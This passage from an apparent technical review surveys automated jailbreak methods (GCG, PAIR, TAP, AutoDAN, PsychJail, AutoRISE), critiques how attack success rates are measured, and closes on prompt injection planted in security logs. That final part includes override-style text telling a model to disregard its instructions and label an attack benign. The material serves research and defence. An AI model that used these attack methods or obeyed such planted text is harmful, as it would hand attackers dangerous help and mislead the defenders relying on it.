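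Search methods differ in how much access to the model they need. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) separates open-box attacks, which need the model's weights, from closed-box attacks, which work by sending prompts to a deployed product and reading its answers. Some methods fall in between and need the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which a few services return along with the text.

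| Method | What the search changes | What it needs from the model it searches on |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (2023) | A string of tokens added to the request | Weights |
| AutoDAN (2023) | A population of readable prompts | Word probabilities |
| PAIR (2023) | One prompt, which an attacker model rewrites | Answers |
| TAP (2023) | Several prompts at once | Answers |
| PsychJail (2026) | The weights of the attacker model | Answers, over many training conversations |
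| AutoRISE (2026) | The program that writes the prompts | Answers |

### Gradient search

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a suffix to the harmful request and searches for the suffix most likely to make the model open its answer with words the attacker has chosen. Usually these are words of agreement, in the hope that a model that has begun to agree will carry on. The search minimises a loss:

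loss = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)]

The tokens t₁ to tₙ are the chosen opening, and each p is the probability the model assigns to one of those tokens given everything before it. For a two-token opening with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is about 2.1. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the whole opening approaches 1.

GCG uses the gradient, computed from the model's weights, to estimate how much each single-token swap in the suffix would change the loss, because testing every possible change would take too long. It tries the most promising swaps, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats. The search uses the loss in place of a judge, which evaluates only the final answers.

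GCG itself is now outdated, but its descendants are still improving. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, a library of 33 attack algorithms of this type and told it to keep writing and testing better ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that products can use as a filter to label messages safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the filter labelled a harmful request safe. On 40 requests that the agent had not seen, the best existing algorithm succeeded 19 times and the agent's best 32 times.

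In another experiment, the agent developed its algorithms on small, unrelated models. The best algorithm then succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection. The strongest earlier algorithm, after automatic tuning, had an 82% success rate.

Most of the progress came from recombining parts of published attacks. On a practice task, the agent reached a loss of 0.12 when it had the whole library of attacks, but got no lower than 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. The new algorithms also worked on other models, but they need the weights of the model they attack. A company that builds its filter on an open-weight model should therefore assume an attacker can run this search against it.

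### Attacker models that revise prompts

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) doesn't require access to the target model's weights. An attacker model receives the goal, the last prompt, the target's answer and the judge's score, then writes a new prompt intended to score higher. Because the attacker writes ordinary prose, it can use persuasion, role-play or anything else it has learned from human writing.

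A single line of revisions can get stuck on a bad idea. TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, keeps several lines going. Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, set out one round as follows:

1. The attacker writes a few variants of each prompt it currently holds.
2. A filter discards variants that have drifted away from the goal.
3. The target answers the rest, and the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10.
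4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

The search stops at a score of 10 or after a set number of rounds. The filter matters because an attacker model can get the target to comply by asking for something harmless instead. It also saves queries because it runs before the target sees the prompt. Morasso and colleagues used three variants per prompt, kept ten prompts and allowed ten rounds, which gives at most 30 new prompts a round.

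They ran TAP against GPT-OSS 120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, on 50 harmful goals. The success rate ranged from 41% to 94% depending on the attacker model, so a TAP success rate means little unless that model is named. The attacker's size doesn't explain the range, because Granite 3.3 with 8 billion parameters reached 89% and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion reached 58%. The figures are approximate because GPT-OSS 120B judged its own answers, and its verdicts matched a human's only moderately well.

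Morasso and colleagues then gave each attacker invented personas and short descriptions of twelve attack strategies, one of which was persuasion. They ran six searches in parallel for each goal, and the success rate rose to between 97% and 100%. Part of the gain came from making more queries, as the average number per goal rose from a range of 30–69 to 88–169. With Llama as the attacker, the strategy descriptions alone added about 35 percentage points, so telling an attacker model which techniques exist can help it a great deal. Only 4% to 8% of individual prompts worked, and the program achieved nearly every goal because it could keep trying, which is why limits on repeated attempts matter.

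### Mutation and selection

Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts, makes altered copies, sometimes combines two, scores the results and keeps the best as parents for the next generation. AutoDAN applies this to readable prompts. The approach needs neither a gradient nor a capable attacker model, but it uses many trials, and the population tends to fill with near copies of one successful prompt. Rainbow Teaming, a later method, counters this by keeping separate top prompts for different categories of attack.

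In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the older methods on Claude Code and Codex, two product-level coding agents that let a model edit files and run commands. They ran each agent with three models from other companies. The table gives some of their results in per cent, with average harm scores for AgentHarm and success rates for Agent Security Bench. The last column gives results for a newer attack that disguises the wording of the request.

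| Benchmark and tool | Model | Plain request | GCG | AutoDAN | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 18.6 |
| AgentHarm, Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.7 | 37.2 | 10.5 | 67.9 |
| AgentHarm, Claude Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 5.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Agent Security Bench, Codex | MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 49.3 | 81.1 |
| Agent Security Bench, Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.1 | 92.1 | 91.1 | 94.6 |
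| Agent Security Bench, Codex | Qwen3.5-35B | 89.2 | 86.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 |

GCG did worse than the plain request in all 11 combinations of benchmark, tool and model that Zhang and colleagues report, though some of the gaps are tiny. The researchers suggest that a strange suffix or a stock opening makes the request look more suspicious to the agent. On Agent Security Bench, the agents also carried out most of the plain requests, so an attacker there hardly needed a jailbreak.

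Zhang and colleagues had no access to the targets' weights, so they optimised the GCG and AutoDAN prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, and reused them on the targets. Their result therefore does not show that gradient search has stopped working. The same family of attacks remains strong when the attacker has the target's own weights, as in *Claudini*.

RedEvoAgent lets an attacker model choose among seven attack tools with the help of a short written guide. A stronger model rewrites the guide after studying past attempts, and the program keeps the new version only if it does better on a separate set of cases. Against MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code, the guide raised the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench from 77.5% to 93.2% and cut the average number of tool calls from 3.0 to 1.8.

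Automated search can overfit to the cases used to select revisions. One revision raised the harm score from 18.5 to 28.1 on the 20 cases used to decide whether to keep it, but lowered the score on the final test from 28.8 to 20.8.

### An attacker trained to persuade

*PsychJail*, from August 2026, combines automated search with the 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues compiled. The researchers searched by training an attacker model to choose a technique and write the message, rather than by looking for one good prompt. The attacker is Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and it gets five turns of conversation with the target. On each turn it writes an analysis of how the target reacted to the last message, the name of a technique, and a new message, which is the only part the target receives.

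Training began with imitation. A much larger model without the usual refusals produced 5,686 example conversations, from which the attacker learned the three-part format. The researchers kept unsuccessful conversations in this set so as not to favour any technique. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the attacker holds several conversations about the same goal and training makes the choices from the better ones more probable. The part of the reward for a successful jailbreak is:

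success reward = the largest value of (judge's score on turn t ÷ t)

Full success therefore earns a reward of 1 on turn 1 and 0.5 on turn 2. A conversation earns this reward only if every turn has all three parts in the right format.

The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, all small open models from 2024 or earlier. Each model had its own attacker, which was trained against that model and then tested on it. The average success rate over three test sets was 87.3%, ranging from about 81% on Llama and Gemma to 95% on Mistral.

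It is hard to tell how much of this comes from persuasion. TROJail, an earlier attacker trained over whole conversations with no list of persuasion techniques, scored 86.2% in the same comparison. The researchers attribute their own attacker's results to its psychological design, citing ablations in which they removed one component at a time and retrained. They ran these ablations only against Qwen2.5-7B.

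| Version of the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 93.0% |
| No preference for early success | 90.4% |
| Success counts even if the analysis is missing or malformed | 87.7% |
| No separate reward for correct format | 84.4% |
| No example conversations | 66.5% |

The ablations show that the training recipe matters, especially the example conversations. They don't show whether the list of 40 persuasion techniques matters, because no version removes the techniques or replaces them with neutral instructions. The required analysis is the component closest to psychological theory and is worth about five points, but the reward for it depends only on its format. An attacker could write a mistaken analysis every time and still receive the full reward for it.

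The attacker's learned strategy is also less conversational than its design suggests. Between 63% and 71% of the test requests succeeded on the first message, before the attacker had any reply to adapt to. It used only 27 of the 40 techniques and relied mainly on storytelling and logical appeal against all four models. Storytelling overlaps with the fictional framing that people used as a jailbreak long before anyone trained a model to do it. The researchers caution that the attacker may simply have neglected the 13 unused techniques, which include reciprocity, so their absence does not prove that the targets resist them.

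### Agents that rewrite their own attack

Most of the methods above change prompts using a fixed procedure written by a person. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) changes the procedure itself. A coding agent edits the program that writes the attack prompts. A fixed test program runs each version for five minutes, has three judge models vote on the answers, and returns a score with a breakdown of what failed. Success counts for 60% of the score, and variety, novelty and coverage of harms and targets make up the rest. The edit stays if the score rises; otherwise the program reverts to the previous version. This is again mutation with selection, except that the agent reads the failures and writes down a hypothesis before each change.

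Gautam and colleagues tested whether the extra freedom helped by running the system against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles under three sets of permissions. In the later cycles, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite anything. The comparison covers only GPT-4.1, which is a fairly compliant target.

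Stronger targets were much harder to jailbreak. Against GPT-5.4 and the older o4-mini, the nine starting techniques, which included role-play and hypothetical framing, levelled off at a success rate of 1–2%. Over 150 cycles, the agent added two more effective techniques: disguising the text of the request and placing a large amount of harmless material before it. Together, these two produced 97% of the successes. The 200 best prompts from the run later succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, while no published prompt set in the comparison exceeded 1.4% on GPT-5.4.

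A parallel run against four easier models needed no newly invented techniques, and 90% of its successes came from role-play, hypothetical framing and planted examples. Against harder targets, the search moved away from social framing and towards features of how models process text. This is only indirect evidence about persuasion, since none of the nine starting techniques was a plain persuasive appeal.

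The run against the stronger models cost about $75 for 258 successes, or roughly 29 cents each. Many of those successes were partly luck, because models generate text with some randomness. When Gautam and colleagues sent the prompts again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

A saved prompt or program also carries no record of why it worked, so its owner can't tell whether a later failure means that someone has fixed the weakness. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built a system that saves explanations. Before each attack, a research agent has to state the weakness it expects to find and what evidence would refute it. Afterwards another agent compares the target's actions with the prediction. An explanation needs at least one successful attack and three confirmations, and it must also satisfy:

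(confirmations + 1) ÷ (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

An explanation confirmed in three of three tests scores 0.8 and passes, while one confirmed in three of six scores 0.5 and fails. One explanation that passed is that an agent may accept a series of routine edits to a software project that together remove its security check.

The targets were again Claude Code and Codex, running models from MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the results don't cover Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models. Attacks using the saved explanations succeeded on 47.0% of unseen cases, with one attempt each and no feedback. The best rival search method, a version of AutoRISE's saved program, reached 32.8%.

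That gap overstates the new system's advantage, because it developed its attacks with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the rivals used Qwen-3.7-Max. The attacks published by the benchmarks' makers, which involve no search, are a better comparison. They averaged 37.0%, ahead of every rival method, and slightly beat the new system on one of the three benchmarks.

Mao and colleagues also removed the agent that audits the explanations every ten rounds. The success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the rate on unseen cases fell by almost 18 points. A search can therefore have a high success rate while finding attacks that fail on other cases.

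### Automated and manual attempts

None of these experiments compares programs with people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest such comparison, using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a site where people attack language models in security puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

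These rates count each user's work on each puzzle as one case, however many attempts it took. Of the individual attempts, 1.97% succeeded. The automated group has only 347 cases, and in 187 of them the user also worked by hand. The success rate was 76.9% in the purely automated cases and 63.1% in the mixed ones.

The comparison is observational. Users chose their own approach, and people who write a program to attack a puzzle are probably more skilled and more determined than average. The labels make this problem worse, because Mulla and colleagues began by labelling any session of more than 1,000 requests automated and any session of ten or fewer manual, so a visitor who gave up after five tries would normally count as a manual failure. The data support the claim that people who automate solve more puzzles, but not the claim that programs write better prompts. When people succeeded by hand,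 they were often about five times faster.

The distinction may not matter much to a defender, since automation lets an attacker make thousands of attempts. Automated attacks also take less and less skill. Dheekonda and colleagues describe an agent that assembles and runs known attacks from instructions in plain English. They report a success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, without anyone writing code. Both they and Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible, which has an interest in automated testing.

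### Transfer

Every method so far depends on seeing something of the model it searches on. An outsider who plants text in a log or a file has no such view of the security assistant, so he depends on transfer from a substitute model. For copied prompts:

transfer rate = prompts that also succeed on the new model ÷ prompts that succeeded on the original and were tried on the new one

Researchers also use the word "transfer" when a trained attacker or an algorithm moves to a new target and starts a fresh search there. Success rates from such tests are of little use for predicting how a blind attacker would do, because a blind attacker can't search on the new target. *PsychJail* reports both kinds of transfer. Its four attackers had average success rates between 57% and 85% on models they had not trained against, but they could read the new target's replies in those tests. When the researchers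 replayed successful conversations unchanged on the other models, the success rate was between 41% and 67%.

An attack's success depends partly on which substitute model the attacker trained on. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker trained on Gemma, a relatively resistant model, succeeded 69% of the time, while the one trained on Mistral, the easiest of the four to attack, succeeded 44% of the time. Gautam and colleagues found a similar pattern with copied prompts. Prompts from the run against easier models worked 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of two of those models, but only 21–23% of the time on Grok 4 and Kimi-K2.5. Prompts from the run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini worked 41–45% of the time on Grok 4 and Kimi-K2.5 but only 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, so practice on one strongly defended model doesn't guarantee success against another.

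A prompt that works on one system is more likely to work on another. Morasso and colleagues took all the prompts that Llama 3.3 had written in their search and tested them on Granite Guardian, a filter the search had not used. About 33% got through, compared with 87% of the prompts that had already worked on GPT-OSS 120B. An attacker who can test prompts on a local model therefore has good reason to do so, even if the victim uses a different one.

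Even if the attacker has practised on the victim's own product, a planted text may fail by chance, as the low repeat rates on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini show. The attacker can reduce that risk by testing each candidate many times and planting only one that works almost every time.

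## What an attack success rate measures

Few of the success rates reported so far measure the same thing. Each depends on the requests tested, the number of tries per request, the judge, how harmful an answer must be to count, and the version and settings of the target model. Changing the requests, the number of tries or the judge can move a rate by tens of percentage points even when the model stays the same.

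Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken many published comparisons of attack success rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They also find the term misleading because the rate usually counts goals rather than attacks, so a goal that is reached on the 400th attempt after 399 failures counts as one success out of one.

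### The requests tested

Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. One is a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which few, if any, usage policies would prohibit.

The earlier comparison reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Much of the reported success may therefore come from models answering requests that the policy allowed.

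### The attempt budget

If every try at a request has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 6.8% in seven tries, 63.4% in 100 and 98.2% in 400. The maximum over Zeng and colleagues' ten passes was 400 tries.

Published papers do compare attacks with budgets this different. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported success rates on Llama 2 of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, the gradient search. The new method sampled 392 answers to each request and needed only one to succeed, while GCG got one answer, from the last suffix its search produced. The gap may reflect a better attack or just the 391 extra attempts.

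To test the effect of repetition alone, they sent the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak, at a high temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two figures come from different judges, and the flawed requests inflate both. Still, anyone who tests a new jailbreak with 50 tries should first show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

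Real tries are not independent in the way the formula assumes, mainly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose 10 requests in 100 have a 10% chance of success per try and the other 90 have none. The average chance is still 1%, but after 400 tries the success rate is 10% instead of the 98% the formula gives. Ten failures in a row suggest that a request is one of the hard ones, so the eleventh try is less likely to succeed than the first.

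Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into a formula. Each request has its own fixed chance per try, and those chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values between 0 and 1. For large N:

share of requests still unbroken after N tries ≈ C × N^(−a)

The constants C and a come from fitting the curve to a small test. When a is low, many requests have a chance of success close to zero on each try, so extra tries raise the success rate slowly. The table applies the model to a curve that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, with a = 0.4 and an average chance of success of 9.1% per try.

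| Tries per request | Success rate if every request has a 9.1% chance | Success rate if the chances vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by about two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a naive method. They also found that the number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker model on the first try but was ahead by the fifteenth.

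The assumption can also fail when an attacker model uses each refusal to write a better prompt, or when a provider suspends suspicious accounts and so prevents later tries. The target's temperature setting matters too. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature on Llama 2, the success rate for one try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries climbed. The added randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and repeated tries make a success on those requests more likely.

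### One plain try against the best of seven

In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), Alizadeh Noughabi and three colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to six open models. An uncensored model reworded each request seven times, once for each of Cialdini's principles of persuasion. The researchers tried each plain request once, but counted the persuasive attack as a success if any of the seven reworded versions worked.

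Seven tries at the plain request would have been a fairer baseline. The experiment doesn't include one, but its success rate could be at most 1 − (1 − p)^7, where p is the average success rate on one try, because differences in success rate between requests can only lower the overall rate.

| Model | Plain request, one try | Ceiling for seven plain tries | Best of seven persuasive versions |
|---|---|---|---|
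| Vicuna | 19.4% | 77.9% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 10.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 79.0% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 13.9% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 81.4% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 5.3% | 29.4% |

On Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the persuasive versions succeeded more often than seven plain tries under the same settings should have. The plain rates for these models are imprecise because they rest on only eight, eleven and four successes. But even if each plain rate were at the top of its 95% confidence interval, seven plain tries should have succeeded less than 25% of the time on each model, and the lowest persuasive rate is 27.7%.

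The comparison is inconclusive for Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Plain repetition might have matched or beaten the persuasive versions, but it might also have done much worse, since a model that always answers the same fifth of the requests and never answers the rest would stay at 20% however often someone asked.

A success rate above the ceiling also doesn't prove that persuasion caused the success. Seven rewordings in any style give seven different prompts to try, and a rewording can soften the request. In the published example, a request for a tool to get around government censorship becomes an invitation to unite for online freedom and privacy. Seven neutral rewordings by the same model would have been a useful control.

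Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report the gains as 56% to 97%, but they divided each increase by the persuasive rate. In percentage points, the increases range from 26 on Llama 3 to 52 on Vicuna.

They also found that the models differ in which principle works best on them. They ranked the principles by how much harmful information the answers contained. Scarcity came first for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority for Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity for DeepSeek-R1. Authority came last for Llama 3, while reciprocity came last for the other five. One model wrote all the rewordings, so the rankings partly reflect which principles it could write convincingly. Still, someone who tested only appeals to authority would have underestimated how much harmful information persuasion can get from Llama 3.

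### How judges err

A judge can count a harmless answer as a success or miss a harmful one. Chouldechova and colleagues write the combined effect as:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

They imagine two models, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

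False alarms distort the measured success rate most when an attack rarely works. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and counts 5% of failures as successes will report a rate of about 6%.

Such errors can favour one target or attack over another. In an earlier study, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for compliance. Meaningless suffixes may also get undue credit, since they can make a model produce confused text that a judge mistakes for an answer.

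Gautam and colleagues, whose AutoRISE system rewrites its own attack program, checked their three judge models against 1,100 answers that people had labelled. Their first set of marking instructions, from the StrongREJECT benchmark, asked whether the model refused and how convincing and specific its answer was. The second asked whether the answer would materially help someone do harm. For each set, they report precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the judges flagged. Dividing recall by precision shows how far the judges over- or undercount.

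| Set of labelled answers | Counted per 100 real successes, first instructions | Counted per 100 real successes, second instructions |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 213 | 115 |
| WildGuardMix | 144 | 84 |
| JailJudge | 91 | 86 |

On JailbreakBench, changing only the judges' instructions nearly halved the number of attacks counted as successful. The second instructions were much better overall, but the judges still overcounted on one set and undercounted on the other two, so no single correction factor would fix their results.

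With the second instructions, each pair of the three judges agreed on 90% to 95% of the answers. A majority vote corrects an error made by only one judge, but not an error that all the judges share. Under the first instructions, the panel as a whole tended to mistake discussion of a topic for harmful help.

### A red-team study of Opus 4.8 and the Fable models

The attack success rates in a recent test of three Anthropic models depend on the requests, budget, judge and target version. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Uncensored open models from the Qwen family wrote the attacks.

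Franco used four families of attack. TAP, a tree search, ran for up to three rounds. PAIR, which revises a prompt after each refusal, made up to 12 revisions in each of eight parallel lines. The persuasion attack reworded each request once, with no feedback from the target. h4rm3l applied six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and stock role-play. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

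| Attack family | Most prompts per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 36 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (partial runs) | 96 | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 1 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 1 | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

TAP and persuasion covered all 7,826 requests on every model. PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, so its success rates on those two models are not comparable. For TAP and persuasion combined, Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate at 2.72%, followed by Opus 4.8 at 5.76% and Fable 5.1 at 8.19%.

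An "attempt" is a whole search in the TAP and PAIR rows, but one disguise on one request in the rows for fixed disguises, which gives 46,956 attempts per model. For the fixed disguises, the success rate per request could be up to six times higher than the rate per attempt. But the 80 successes on Opus 4.8 could cover at most 80 requests, or 1% of the requests, which supports Franco's conclusion that fixed disguises have nearly stopped working on these models.

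The judges had an even larger effect. During each attack, a single model scored the answers, and only those it flagged went to the panel. On Opus 4.8 under PAIR, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged attempts. Franco reports a success rate of 7.66%, which implies that the scorer flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 attempts. A study that used only the scorer would therefore have reported a success rate of 49%. Because the panel reviewed only flagged attempts, it could remove false positives but not recover successes the scorer had missed.

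Franco also recalculated the combined rates for TAP and persuasion with every possible voting rule.

| Model | 1 vote needed | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule. Opus 4.8 is the weakest model if one or two votes suffice, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest if three or more judges must agree. The drop in attack success rate from four votes to five is mostly due to one strict judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four judges each called between 58% and 67% harmful. The four-vote rule therefore usually requires all four of the other judges to agree.

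Gemini agreed with the other judges on 53% to 59% of these answers, far below the agreement in AutoRISE. This may be partly because Franco's panel saw only answers that a scorer had already flagged, while the AutoRISE sets include many answers that people had labelled harmless.

The study's main claim is that persuasion separates the models more than adaptive search does, and the rates support this. The highest rate is 1.7 times the lowest under TAP and 18 times the lowest under persuasion. Franco then counted only attempts that drew a reply, because Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the prompts in these two families. The TAP rates moved closer together, to 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, while the persuasion rates stayed far apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively.

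This adjustment scores each model only on the prompts it answered, so it compares models on different sets of prompts. It also ignores the value of an empty reply, which is a good outcome for anyone trying to prevent harmful answers.

The high persuasion rate on Fable 5.1 needs more caution, because Franco tested that model later and with a newer attacker model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rate of both attack families about equally, but that doesn't follow, because a single prompt without feedback depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can recover from a poor start. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

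Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did face the same attacker, and Opus's attack success rate was 7 times Fable's under persuasion and 1.7 times Fable's under TAP. The claim therefore holds for ratios. In percentage points, TAP separates the two models slightly more than persuasion does (3.5 points against 2.6), but not when empty replies are excluded.

The choice of requests could also have reversed the ranking. On cybersecurity requests, the combined rate was 9.2% for Opus 4.8, 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1, so a test limited to that subject would have made Opus 4.8 look by far the weakest. On requests about psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 failed 45.6% of the time. It was better than Fable 5 on child safety under TAP and worse in most other categories. When a vendor moves to a newer model, even a minor version update, customers can't assume that the old rates still apply.

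### A broken refusal and useful help

A model that doesn't refuse may still give the attacker nothing useful. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues calculated attack success rates by checking answers for stock refusal phrases. On plain requests, Llama 3's rate was 20.0%, about ten times Gemma 3's 2.1%. The researchers also had a language model score the harmful information in each answer from 0 to 1, and on that measure Llama 3 averaged only 0.019, a fifth of Gemma 3's 0.095.

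An answer can also look like a refusal but give real help. Franco read a sample of the successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the answers opened with defensive, educational or refusing language, then supplied what the attacker wanted. One declined to assist with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A program that looks for refusal phrases, or a person who reads only the first lines, would mistake many of these answers for refusals.

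A jailbroken model can also comply but answer poorly, because the disguise that defeats the safeguard makes the task harder. Researchers call this loss of performance a jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it for Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, and Opus 4.6, the most capable model they tested, lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Performance fell more on tasks that needed reasoning than on tasks that needed recall. The strongest jailbreak against current filters caused almost no loss.

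Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. This seems right because the tax shrinks as models improve, and a determined attacker will look for the jailbreak with the lowest tax. For attack code, how much the help a jailbroken model still gives matters depends on severity.

### From a test rate to a deployed product

Franco warns that at millions of interactions a day, success rates of this size mean a steady stream of harmful answers. The warning has no usage data behind it, and the rates apply only to attacks:

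expected harmful answers per day = attacks per day × success rate per attack

If a product handles a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is a persuasion attack as good as Franco's, it faces 100 attacks a day. Those would produce about eight harmful answers a day at Fable 5.1's rate and one every two or three days at Fable 5's. If only one conversation in a million is such an attack, even Fable 5.1 gives a harmful answer about once in 13 days. The share of attacks matters as much as the success rate, and jailbreak tests don't measure it. For a triage tool, the expected number of successful attacks is likewise the success rate times the number of malicious alerts that carry planted text, which may be a tiny part of the queue.

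Franco tested the models directly, without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that a product would add, which should lower the rate. But real attackers choose their requests rather than drawing them at random from a list of 7,826. On requests about phishing and ransomware, Opus 4.8 failed 26.7% of the time and Fable 5.1 never did. Someone seeking that kind of help can try several models and attacks, and needs only one attempt to work.

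## Assistants misled by the logs and files they analyse

Most of the attackers described so far send the model a request and read its answer. An outsider who wants the model to wrongly judge something benign writes text into material that the defender's systems will collect and pass to the model.

### Fields the attacker writes

An instruction hidden in a CV works only if somebody gives the CV to a model. An intruder has a more reliable route. Pandey and Bhujang point out that servers log incoming requests by design, so a single request can carry both an attack and a false explanation of it. Shah (2026) notes in *LogJack* that error messages usually repeat the input that caused the error, so an ordinary user who can make an application fail may also be able to put text in a company's cloud logs without special access.

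Other security tasks have the same weakness. A malware author chooses the file names, version details and readable text inside a program. Most programs are too large to give to a model whole, so a tool extracts selected items. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short passage can then influence the model far more than its share of the file suggests. The owner of a phishing site controls its code, images and address, and can include text that the model reads but visitors never see. A programmer who submits a change to a software project writes the code comments and the description of the change.

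The defender can't just delete all the text an attacker might have written, because it contains much of the evidence. The SQL fragment in the earlier example arrived in the page address. An assistant has to read the address closely to find the attack, but give no weight to anything written there about the address itself.

### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang's May 2026 experiment tested how well GPT-4o mini makes that distinction. The 120 malicious entries in each condition recorded attacks such as SQL injection and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. A program added text to one attacker-controlled field in each of them. The text was of one of four kinds:

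- **Plain override:** an order to disregard earlier instructions and call the entry benign.
- **False authority:** a note claiming that the security team has cleared the entry, as in the earlier example.
- **Imitated structure:** text that looks like the end of the log, followed by what looks like an official benign verdict.
- **Disguised command:** an override with a prefix that makes it look like encoded data.

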